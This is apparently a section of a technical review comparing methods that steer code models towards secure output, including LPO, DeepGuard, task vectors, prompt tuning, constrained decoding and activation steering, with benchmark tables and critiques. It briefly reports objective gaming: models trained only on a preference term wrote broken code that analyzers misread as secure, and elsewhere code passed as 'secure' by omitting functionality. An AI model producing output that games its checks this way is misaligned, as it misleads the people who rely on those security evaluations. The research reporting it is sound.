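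SafeCoder's gains mostly did not extend to weaknesses outside its training data. On 15 scenarios covering ten such weaknesses, security rose from 57.7% to 67.4% in Mistral-7B, but in three other models it changed by between −4.0 and +1.1 points.

SafeCoder also does worse on some tests that check security and function together. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested the released SafeCoder version of CodeLlama-7B on their benchmark, and it wrote much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did. Quan and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. SafeCoder's training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of secure code from 75.9% to 87.2% on a security-only benchmark, but lowered its share of programs that were both working and secure from 28.9% to 19.2% on CWEval's C and C++ tasks.

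*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examines 20 cases where SafeCoder had turned working but insecure code into secure but broken code. In 12 of them, the code broke because the model had left out the part related to the vulnerability.

### Localized preference optimization

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Secure and vulnerable programs form natural pairs, but most of their tokens are usually the same. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which adds masks to an existing method called SimPO.

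Let $\mathbf{x}^+$ be the secure program and $\mathbf{x}^-$ the vulnerable one, with masks $m^+$ and $m^-$. LPO computes a preference score from the changed tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|\mathbf{x}^+|}\sum_t m_t^+ \log P(x_t^+ \mid x_{<t}^+, \mathbf{i}) - \frac{\beta}{|\mathbf{x}^-|}\sum_t m_t^- \log P(x_t^- \mid x_{<t}^-, \mathbf{i}).$$

The score rises when the secure tokens become more likely or the vulnerable ones less likely. The full loss is

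$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_t (1-m_t^+) \log P(x_t^+ \mid x_{<t}^+, \mathbf{i}),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Hasan and colleagues set $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 5.4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. SVEN's contrastive loss compares two prefixes on one program, whereas LPO compares two programs under one model.

Models trained with only the preference term began to write incoherent or unparseable code. Hasan and colleagues describe this as gaming the objective, because an analyzer can wrongly classify such code as secure.

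The formula suggests why. Suppose both programs have 100 tokens, with 26 changed tokens in the secure version and 16 in the vulnerable one, which is about the average share for each in the training data. Even if the model gave every changed secure token a probability of 1, $\Delta$ would reach 5.4 only if the changed vulnerable tokens averaged a probability of about 0.03. Training therefore sharply lowers the probability of those tokens, but the preference term does nothing to keep the rest of the program sensible.

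The last term of the loss corrects this by applying ordinary likelihood training to the secure program's unchanged tokens. It serves the same purpose as SVEN's KL penalty, but pulls the model towards the training program rather than towards its own earlier predictions.

When a fix only inserts code, the vulnerable program's mask is empty, so the preference term has no vulnerable tokens to discourage. $\Delta$ then can't rise above zero or reach the target of 5.4, and the term acts almost exactly like a masked likelihood loss on the inserted code.

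Hasan and colleagues trained on DiSCo, a set of 9,987 Python examples written by GPT-4o that covers 431 CWEs. They first used ordinary training on the secure programs to teach each model to explain the likely weakness before writing code, and then applied LPO. For SecurityEval prompts, the table shows the percentage of valid programs in which CodeQL or Bandit found any weakness. It then shows pass@1 on a version of HumanEval.

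| Model | Insecure: original | Insecure: SafeCoder | Insecure: ordinary training | Insecure: LPO | pass@1: ordinary training | pass@1: LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 | 50.9 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 | 51.7 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 50.3 | 27.4 | 14.7 | 37.1 | 28.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 | 49.8 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 38.2 | 38.9 |

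Ordinary training on DiSCo accounts for more than half of the improvement in every model. LPO then cut the share of insecure code by another 8 to 20 percentage points, although Mistral's pass@1 fell by more than a fifth.

The pass@1 scores are weak evidence about whether the secure code works, because security and function were tested on different tasks with different prompts. In the security tests, the model explained the likely weakness before writing code, while in the functional tests it wrote code without that step.

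Removing parts of the method from StarCoder2-7B gave these results:

| Version | Insecure programs | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| Without masks | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Without training on unchanged tokens | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Without security explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The version without masks is plain SimPO, which also lacks the training on unchanged tokens and used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. It performed almost the same as ordinary training, so SimPO may have had too little effect at those settings. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of masks. The version without training on unchanged tokens also used the lower values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so it is uncertain exactly how much removing that training hurts performance.

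DiSCo's masks also pick up changes unrelated to the weakness. In one example, the vulnerable program uses an outdated encryption protocol to fetch a web page. The secure version removes the protocol but also adds a time limit and error handling, which the masks mark as security code. When Hasan and colleagues inspected errors, they found that the trained models sometimes added unnecessary error handling, which the masks may have encouraged.

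LPO generalized better than SafeCoder. Hasan and colleagues removed from DiSCo every CWE found in two of the test sets, then trained StarCoder2-7B again. It wrote insecure programs for SecurityEval 16.6% of the time, still far below the original 56.3%. DiSCo's breadth probably helped, since many related weaknesses remained in the training data.

### DeepGuard

In *DEEPGUARD* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues used SVEN's fix pairs but not its masks. They suspected that a model's last layer, which prepares the next-token prediction, loses information about vulnerabilities. To check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer of five open code models. In four models, the vulnerability signal peaked in an earlier layer and was weaker in the last. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 at its peak to 0.33 in the last layer.

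DeepGuard therefore combines each token's internal vectors from the top four layers, using attention to decide how much each layer counts. A small network, the analyzer, turns the result into a security score between 0 and 1. The scores for a whole program are averaged, giving $\bar{s}_{\text{sec}}$ for the secure version and $\bar{s}_{\text{vul}}$ for the vulnerable one. The loss that replaces SVEN's contrastive loss is

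$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \mu - (\bar{s}_{\text{sec}} - \bar{s}_{\text{vul}})\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the gap that training aims for. Averaging brings back the dilution that masks avoid. If only five tokens in 100 had different scores, the gap between the programs could be at most 0.05.

The choice of layers also fits the evidence poorly. In the four models where the signal peaked early, the peak was below the top four layers, and in three of them it was less than a third of the way up. However, using those four layers worked better than using only the last one, raising secure-pass@1 in Seed-Coder-8B from 73.8% to 80.7%.

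DeepGuard trains a LoRA adapter with a combination of this loss, an ordinary likelihood loss on the secure program, and a KL penalty. The penalty differs from SVEN's in two ways. It measures the divergence of the original model from the trained one, so it more heavily penalizes large drops in the probability of tokens that were likely under the original model. It also covers every token in the secure program, including the changed ones.

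Because the likelihood loss also covers every token, DeepGuard doesn't hold neutral code fixed the way SVEN does. If the two losses count equally at a token, their sum is lowest when the token's probability is halfway between its original value and 1. For example, a neutral token's probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

DeepGuard also adjusts the model's token probabilities directly during code generation. During training, it keeps a list of scores that rise for tokens in secure programs and fall for tokens in vulnerable ones. For example, `subprocess` ends up at 0.75 and `format` at −1. DeepGuard applies these scores at every generation step, more strongly when the analyzer rates the prompt as risky.

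Huang and colleagues tested the method on 18 CodeGuard+ scenarios covering the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training set. The table gives secure-pass@1.

| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6 | 70.5 | 52.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8 | 68.1 | 58.1 | 70.4 |
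| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.9% over SVEN. That is a relative figure, equal to about 8 percentage points.

Much of the gain may come from the token scores and not from the adapter. With the scores switched off, Seed-Coder-8B's secure-pass@1 was 61.5%, no better than the original model's 61.8%. But adding the scores to the adapter lowered Seed-Coder's pass@1 on HumanEval, which tests ordinary coding tasks, from 79.6% to 72.1%. Training without the KL penalty lowered pass@1 on the security scenarios from 86.6% to 74.1%.

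### Comparing the changes in the weights

Masked losses should teach a model what separates secure code from vulnerable code, not just how to imitate the training examples. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, tested this by looking at the weights. They trained one copy of a model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights. These differences are called task vectors.

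They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across six models, ordinary training gave similarities of 0.33 to 0.77, so learning secure code and learning vulnerable code changed the weights in similar ways. SafeCoder's training gave 0.16 to 0.58. LPO separated the two vectors most, with similarities of −0.73 to −0.52 in the Qwen and DeepSeek models and close to 0 in the two StarCoder2 models.

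The result for LPO follows partly from how it is trained. Training the secure copy raises $\Delta$ and training the vulnerable copy lowers it, so the preference terms push the weights in opposite directions whatever the masks select. Comparing LPO with an unmasked version would show what the masks add. SafeCoder's result is harder to compare because SafeCoder also used different training data.

Wang, Das and colleagues used the LPO vectors to build a new model, SecVecCoder. It adds the secure change $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ to the original weights and subtracts one and a half times the vulnerable change $\tau_{\text{vul}}$:

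$$W = W_{\text{orig}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - 1.5\,\tau_{\text{vul}}.$$

This brings back SVEN's idea of training towards vulnerable code to steer away from it. The table gives secure-pass@1 on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios. All the LPO training here used SVEN's 803 pairs.

| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard | LPO alone | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 90.4 |
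| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 80.2 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 63.1 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 74.8 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 64.2 | 70.6 |

SecVecCoder did best on five of the six models. Subtracting the vulnerable change added 4 to 20 points to the results of LPO alone. Without this step, LPO scored below SafeCoder on four models, even though it separated the weight changes better. SecVecCoder's results are probably somewhat inflated, because Wang, Das and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 using the same 17 scenarios.

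Results for the older methods vary greatly between studies. SafeCoder scored 77.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in Wang, Das and colleagues' test but 52.7% in Huang and colleagues' test, although the original model's scores were only three points apart. The prompts may be one reason, since the first test used the instruction format that SafeCoder was designed for. Given this variation, small leads in either table are weak evidence that one method is better.

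All these models have at most 8 billion parameters and are well behind current ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 methods for improving the security and other qualities of generated code, using the newer Gemma 4 31B. The baseline generated several programs and kept the one that ranked best, partly according to an analyzer. Only one method clearly beat this baseline on the method's main goal, which is about as many as chance would produce. The security methods reduced analyzer alerts far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

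### The methods side by side

| Method | Part trained | Kept from SVEN | In place of the contrastive loss | In place of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | All weights, or LoRA | Masks, masked likelihood loss, fix pairs | Unlikelihood loss on changed vulnerable tokens | Ordinary instruction data |
| LPO | LoRA | Masks | Preference for the secure program's changed tokens over the vulnerable program's | Likelihood loss on the secure program's unchanged tokens |
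| DeepGuard | LoRA and an analyzer | Fix pairs, a KL penalty | Gap between the programs' average security scores | KL penalty in the opposite direction, on every token of the secure program |
| SecVecCoder | Two LoRA adapters, then combined | Masks, fix pairs, training towards both properties | LPO's preference loss, then subtraction of the vulnerable change | Likelihood loss on unchanged tokens, as in LPO |

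## How do prefixes compare with other ways to steer a code model?

A prefix is a small addition that steers a model without changing its weights. Several other methods also leave the weights unchanged. Some train a different kind of add-on, constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can generate, and activation steering adds a fixed vector to one of the model's layers. Researchers have compared most of these methods with SVEN or with what they call a "secure prefix", but the comparisons need careful reading.

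### Other small trained add-ons

The widest comparison is the 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which covers seven methods and eight open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. The methods are SVEN, plain prefix tuning, prompt tuning, P-tuning, IA3, LoRA and QLoRA. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two much smaller trained matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, this trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model whose weights are compressed to 4 bits each. P-tuning resembles prompt tuning but produces its input vectors with a small extra network.

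Lee and colleagues trained each add-on on their large set of secure Python snippets. They then gave the models 81 task descriptions covering 13 CWEs and generated one program per task at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 486 programs per setting. Their main measure, the overall secure rate, is the share of all 486 programs that compile and produce no findings in static analysis. The table gives this rate for five of the models.

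| Model | Original | LoRA | SVEN | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-1B | 53.50 | 44.44 | 53.70 | 57.41 | 60.70 |
| CodeGen-6B | 33.13 | 38.07 | 46.50 | 44.44 | 47.12 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 58.02 | 65.02 | 69.14 | 70.78 | 74.69 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.14 | 65.64 | 68.31 | 68.93 | 71.81 |
| CodeGen2-16B | 67.28 | 74.49 | 72.43 | 79.22 | 80.86 |

Prompt tuning did best on seven of the eight models, and plain prefix tuning beat SVEN on six, often by less than two points. On CodeGen2-16B, prompt tuning and prefix tuning differ by only 8 programs out of 486, which is well within chance, so the paper's claim that prompt tuning was significantly better than every other method can't be right for prefix tuning.

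Part of each gain in the overall secure rate comes from more programs compiling. With prompt tuning, the share of CodeGen2-16B's programs that compiled rose from 86.8% to 95.5%, and the share of compiled programs that were secure rose from 77.5% to 84.7%. The increase in compilation alone would have raised the overall secure rate by almost 7 points, out of a total gain of 13.6. Almost all of LoRA's gain on this model came from compilation, since 77.7% of its compiled programs were secure, compared with 77.5% before tuning.

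Compiling is also the only check on whether these programs work as intended. Lee and colleagues did measure function on HumanEval, where CodeGen2-16B's pass@1 was 19.9% originally and 20.3% to 20.7% with SVEN, prefix tuning and prompt tuning. The add-ons therefore did little harm to ordinary coding, but these scores don't rule out the problem that CodeGuard+ exposed, where programs count as secure because they omit the risky step. A manual review of 200 programs generated at temperature 1 found that 94.5% kept the intended function, which is surprisingly high for models that fail most of HumanEval's short problems on the first attempt.

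The comparison is least fair to SVEN. Lee and colleagues say they used the same data for all seven methods, but those data contain only secure code, without the vulnerable versions that SVEN's masks and contrastive loss require. Their SVEN settings also list a "security weight" of 0.7, a "functionality weight" of 0.3 and an extra network for producing the prefix, none of which matches He and Vechev's design. The SVEN column is therefore weak evidence about prefixes trained on fix pairs. The other columns are easier to compare because those methods share the same loss and dataset.

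Some of the study's numbers also conflict. The text says that prompt tuning beat SVEN on CodeGen2-7B by 73.66% to 72.43%, but those are compilation rates. The overall secure rates were 63.79% and 60.70%. A larger problem concerns temperature. Each temperature contributed 81 programs, so the average of the six rates should equal the overall rate. For CodeGen2-16B it does not:

| Temperature | Original | SVEN | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning |
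|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| 0.4 | 59.3 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 70.4 |
| 0.8 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| 1.0 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Average of all six | 62.3 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 71.4 |
| Overall rate as reported | 67.3 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 80.9 |

By the averages, SVEN made this model slightly less secure instead of five points more secure, and the gain from plain prefix tuning falls from 12 points to under 5. Prompt tuning still has the highest average on all eight models, so its ranking above the other methods is fairly reliable within this study, but the sizes of the gains are not.

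It is odd that prompt tuning wins at all, since a prefix can do everything a trained prompt of the same length can, and more. But Lee and colleagues made their prompts longer than their prefixes, with 20 positions versus 10 on the 16-billion-parameter model and 50 versus 20 on the models with 6 or 7 billion. They also trained the prompts with larger steps. Either difference could matter more than the prefix's greater expressive power.

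### A smaller study on C code

Prompt tuning's lead does not hold everywhere. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared it with prefix tuning on C code in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, a conference poster from Sungkyunkwan University. They took 37,540 files with vulnerabilities from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and repaired them with hand-written text-matching rules. One rule inserts a null-pointer check after a call to `malloc`. Others replace unsafe functions, free memory or close files. The training set consisted of the 33,975 repaired files in which CodeQL found no problems.

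The test used 68 prompts designed to elicit vulnerable code. The table shows how many programs compiled and, of those, how many had no weakness that CodeQL detected.

| Model | Original: compiled | Original: secure | Prompt tuning: compiled | Prompt tuning: secure | Prefix tuning: compiled | Prefix tuning: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 21 | 10 | 38 | 27 | 35 | 18 |
| CodeGen-16B | 39 | 22 | 39 | 25 | 36 | 21 |
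| StarCoder2-3B | 32 | 20 | 52 | 36 | 51 | 36 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 35 | 19 | 30 | 26 | 54 | 43 |

Prompt tuning worked better on the CodeGen models, and prefix tuning worked much better on StarCoder2-7B. With so few programs, only the largest differences are meaningful, but they show that no single method is best for every model. As in the Python study, much of the improvement came from more programs compiling. StarCoder2-3B wrote 16 additional secure programs with either add-on, mostly because about 20 more of its programs compiled. Chae and colleagues suggest that the repaired files were also better structured, which may have taught the models to write cleaner code. They ran no functional tests, and they used CodeQL both to select the training data and to judge the results.

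They could also have used their 33,975 repaired files as fix pairs, but did not. Each file has a vulnerable original that differs from it only where a repair rule made an edit. This would have given them more than 40 times as many pairs as SVEN has, with no refactoring mixed in. The pairs would be less varied than real fixes, because they would all come from a few rules, but they would allow a direct test of whether SVEN's losses improve on plain prefix tuning when both use the same programs.

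### Is code safer at a high or a low temperature?

Lee and colleagues report that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the overall secure rate by an average of 38 percentage points, far more than any add-on did. They recommend temperatures of 0.8 to 1. In He and Vechev's tests, by contrast, SVEN's secure prefix worked better at low temperatures, while the original models' average security hardly changed with temperature.

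Lee and colleagues argue that a model at low temperature keeps repeating the most common patterns in its training data, many of them insecure, and that more random sampling produces rarer, safer patterns more often. In samples of 1,000 programs, the share containing secure function calls that were rare in the training data rose from 12.4% at temperature 0 to 28.7% at temperature 1.

A simple version of this could explain a rise, but not one this large. Suppose each program's security depends on a single choice between a secure and an insecure token. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token, and CodeGen2-16B's original security rate was 35.8%. In the other 64.2% of cases, the secure token would have a probability of at most one half. So at most $35.8 + 32.1 = 67.9\%$ of programs could be secure at temperature 1, but the reported rate was 80.2%.

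The explanation is more plausible if there are several safe options. If the insecure option has a probability of 0.3 and seven safe options have 0.1 each, the model is always insecure at temperature 0 and safe 70% of the time at temperature 1. Compilation may also contribute. At temperature 0, small models can repeat a line until they reach the length limit, and a program that doesn't compile counts against the overall secure rate. Lee and colleagues say that the effect remained after they controlled for compilation. Sampling at a higher temperature may also make the model drift from the task, so that it more often leaves out the code an analyzer would flag.

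For the steered models, the disagreement may have more to do with training than with temperature. Low temperature helps when the secure token is the most likely one. SVEN's prefix made it so in nearly every scenario, but the add-ons trained on secure snippets apparently did not. At temperature 0, prompt tuning lowered the overall secure rate on six of the eight models and raised it only on CodeGen2-16B. It seems to have made secure code more likely without making it the most likely output, and more random sampling helps in that case.

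Later work supports He and Vechev on temperature. When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 in tests of DeepGuard on Seed-Coder-8B, secure-pass@1 rose by 11.77% and pass@1 also improved. *CoGate* gives an explanation that may apply to steering in general. Its system uses a second model, trained on security, to propose tokens while the main model writes. A high temperature flattens the second model's probabilities, so more of its proposals are noise. Huang and colleagues required working code and Lee and colleagues did not, so a low temperature is the safer default for a model with a well-trained secure prefix.

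### Constrained decoding

A prefix changes the model's next-token probabilities. Constrained decoding leaves those probabilities alone and changes how the software picks tokens, requiring some phrases in the program and forbidding others. Fu and colleagues, who built CodeGuard+, tried constrained decoding as an alternative to SVEN.

They wrote constraints for all 91 prompts in the benchmark. Many are just the name of a safe function, such as `snprintf` in place of `sprintf`, which can write past the end of a buffer. Others are templates. For prompts that read from an array, the template is a bounds check with gaps for the index and the size, which might become `if (i >= 0 && i < 3)` for a three-element array. Using a safe library covers 42 of the prompts, checking the user's input covers 19, and keeping untrusted data separate from commands covers 12.

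Their main method, constrained beam sampling, adds the constraints to ordinary beam sampling. At each step, the software extends its partial programs by sampling next tokens, skipping any that would complete a forbidden phrase. It also creates extensions by forcing in the next token of a required phrase. It then groups the candidates by how much of the required text they contain and keeps the most likely ones from each group. Without the grouping, a program that had just received an improbable forced token would usually be discarded in favor of programs extended without one.

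| CodeGen-2.7B | Decoding | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Beam sampling | 61.35 | 33.77 |
| Original | Constrained | 61.05 | 51.25 |
| Secure prefix | Beam sampling | 55.24 | 36.30 |
| Secure prefix | Constrained | 54.20 | 46.26 |

Constraints raised secure-pass@1 by 17.5 points with almost no loss of working code, whereas the prefix raised it by 2.5 points. Using both was worse than using constraints alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the prefix harms functional correctness, and the figures support this explanation. Under constraints, about 85% of working programs were secure with or without the prefix, so the prefix added no security and left fewer working programs.

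Constraints also helped with weaknesses that SVEN never trained on, where the original model reached 44.26% with constraints, compared with 27.88% for the prefix with ordinary beam sampling. Constraints reduced functional correctness more on larger models. CodeLlama-34B's secure-pass@1 rose from 48.99% to 60.85%, but its pass@1 fell from 81.65% to 69.84%.

These are strong results, but constrained decoding used information that the prefix did not. Someone who knew which weakness each prompt invites had written down what the safe code should contain. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for this, which is plausible for a known benchmark. During an ordinary task, a programmer would have to notice the risk first, and one who has noticed it and knows the right function has already done much of what is needed to write safe code. The same reservation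 applies to their finding that six open models with constraints beat GPT-4, which scored 47.45% without any hints. A closer comparison would put the same information in the prompt.

A required phrase can also end up in the wrong place. For example, a null-pointer check protects the program only if it comes before the pointer's first use. This problem was worse for MuCoLa, another method that Fu and colleagues adapted. MuCoLa starts with a complete draft and adjusts all its tokens together. On StarCoder2-3B, its secure-pass@1 was 39.60%, below the 46.12% of unconstrained beam sampling, because pass@1 fell by about 30 points. MuCoLa also confused similar punctuation marks, such as square and round brackets, an error that matters little in prose but breaks a program.

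Even constrained beam sampling does not always satisfy its constraints. In the experiments, the software generated programs until ten met the constraints or it had made 100 attempts. Wang and colleagues point out in the SecVecCoder paper that any protection that depends on the decoding procedure adds overhead every time the model runs. A prefix adds very little overhead. Lee and colleagues measured an extra 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per generation for prefix and prompt tuning.

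### Activation steering

A transformer carries a vector for each token from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Activation steering changes this vector by adding a fixed one that points towards the desired behaviour. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* applies this to secure code generation in a system called SCS-Code (2026).

SCS-Code computes its vector from contrasting examples. Each prompt shows the model a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labelled (A) and (B), and asks it to choose. The software runs the model once with the secure answer filled in and once with the insecure answer, and records the activations $\mathbf{a}_l$ at layer $l$ both times. Over $n$ such prompts $x_i$, the vector is the average difference:

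$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{a}_l(x_i, \text{secure answer}) - \mathbf{a}_l(x_i, \text{insecure answer})\Big].$$

The secure version is (A) in about half the prompts and (B) in the rest, so that the letter's effect cancels out in the average. Suppose an activation had two numbers, and the difference was $(2, 1)$ when the secure answer was (A) and $(-2, 1)$ when it was (B). The average is $(0, 1)$, which keeps only the part that depended on security.

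About 50 examples were enough. The vector they gave was already about 99% aligned with the one from the full set of more than 400. No gradient descent is involved, so a developer needs only enough memory to run the model. To choose the layer, the researchers checked where adding the vector most often changed the model's answer to the (A) or (B) question. In Llama 3.1-8B, this was around layers 13 to 15 of 32. While the model writes code, the software then replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

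$$\mathbf{a}_l + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

for every token, including those in the prompt. The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in the main tests.

SCS-Code is less selective than a prefix, whose effect on an attention head varies from token to token. It adds the same vector before a database query as before a variable name, so any difference in effect has to come from the later layers.

The gains on CodeGuard+ were modest but appeared in all six models.

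| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, steered | secure-pass@1, original | secure-pass@1, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 52.9 | 53.1 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75.9 | 78.8 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 | 76.5 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 | 84.4 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 | 72.9 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Unlike SVEN's prefix on CodeGen, the vector mostly did not reduce the amount of working code, and in three models it clearly increased it. The vector's direction and strength both matter. Random vectors of the same length left Llama 3.1's secure-pass@1 at 49.0%. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 slightly increased Llama 3.1's security rate but lowered its secure-pass@1 to 48.4%, below the original model's score. Steering in the opposite direction should make code less secure, and it clearly did in Mistral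 and DeepSeek-Coder, but in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, secure-pass@1 was marginally above the original score.

On CWEval, which runs each program to check its security, steering raised the share of working, secure programs by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points in the four models tested.

The paper also reports that SCS-Code beats a "Secure Code Prefix" on secure-pass@1, by 46.4% to 13.7% on StarCoder2-7B and by 52.9% to 46.2% on Llama 3.1. But this "prefix" is the written comment about security that led StarCoder2-7B to produce so much useless code, and it contains no trained vectors. It is also a weak baseline, because Llama 3.1 did worse with the comment than without it. The result is evidence against writing such comments for models that only continue code, but it isn't evidence about learned prefixes. The paper did not test SVEN; it used SafeCoder to represent methods that require training.

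Steering did far better than SafeCoder on CodeLlama, with 48.2% against 25.5%. On Mistral the two methods were about level, with Mistral's own steered score at 48.7% and SafeCoder at 49.0%. The paper's comparison lists 42.2% for steering on Mistral, but this is probably a copying error, because all the SCS-Code figures given there match those for unsteered CodeLlama.

Constrained decoding scored higher than steering on both models where the paper compared them, by 6.3 points on Llama 3.1 and 2.0 points on DeepSeek-Coder. Combining the two methods raised the scores further, to 61.6% and 63.5% respectively. Adding SVEN's prefix to constrained decoding had lowered the score. Steering vectors may therefore be easier than prefixes to combine with other methods, although the two combinations were tested on different models.

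### A second vector for correctness

Stronger steering brings back the conflict between security and function. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, found this conflict in all the single-vector methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, DuoSteer, adds a separate vector for correctness. They compute the safety vector from safe and vulnerable programs that the model wrote for the same prompt, and the correctness vector from safe programs that work and safe programs that don't. The correctness vector targets a failure that SVEN's losses can't detect, in which a program is secure only because it does nothing useful.

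DuoSteer acts on individual attention heads. To find the right ones, Yan and Yao switched off one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. They also trained a classifier on each head's output to see which outputs best distinguished safe from vulnerable code. The two rankings of heads were practically unrelated, and steering the heads that the classifier ranked highest worked worst. A layer or head can evidently carry information about security without much affecting what the model writes.

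For unsafe deserialization, DuoSteer cut the share of programs that CodeQL flagged from 64.7% to zero, with 94.1% of programs judged correct. For cross-site scripting, the flagged share fell from 54.9% to 3.9%, but correctness also fell, from 90.2% to 82.3%. Each test had only 51 questions. A language model was the main judge of correctness, although unit tests were available as a further check for three of the five weaknesses. DuoSteer also uses different vectors, heads and strengths for each weakness, so someone has to know which weakness to guard against. The baselines were fine-tuning and written hints, so this comparison also omits learned prefixes.

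### What each method needs

No single test covers all these methods on the same model, so their requirements may be a better guide to choosing between them than their scores. The table includes written instructions because they are the only option for a customer who can only send text to a model.

| Method | Training | Data | Access to the model | Work for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's prefixes | Gradient descent on about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has | 803 fix pairs | Weights for training, stored keys and values in use | None |
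| Plain prefix or prompt tuning | Gradient descent on a small set of vectors | Secure code only, 33,975 to 140,668 examples in the two studies | Weights for training, stored keys and values or input vectors in use | None |
| LoRA | Gradient descent on compact weight updates | Secure code or fix pairs, depending on the loss | Weights | None |
| Constrained decoding | None | None | Next-token probabilities and control of sampling | Someone writes the required and forbidden phrases, and the software may need many attempts |
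| SCS-Code | None, but the developer must choose a layer | About 50 contrasting pairs | Activations of one layer | None |
| DuoSteer | None, but the developer must choose heads and strengths | Hundreds of labelled pairs per weakness for safety, and about 400 for correctness | Outputs of individual attention heads | Someone identifies the likely weakness |
| Written instruction | None | None | Text only | None for a general instruction, or someone names the weakness |
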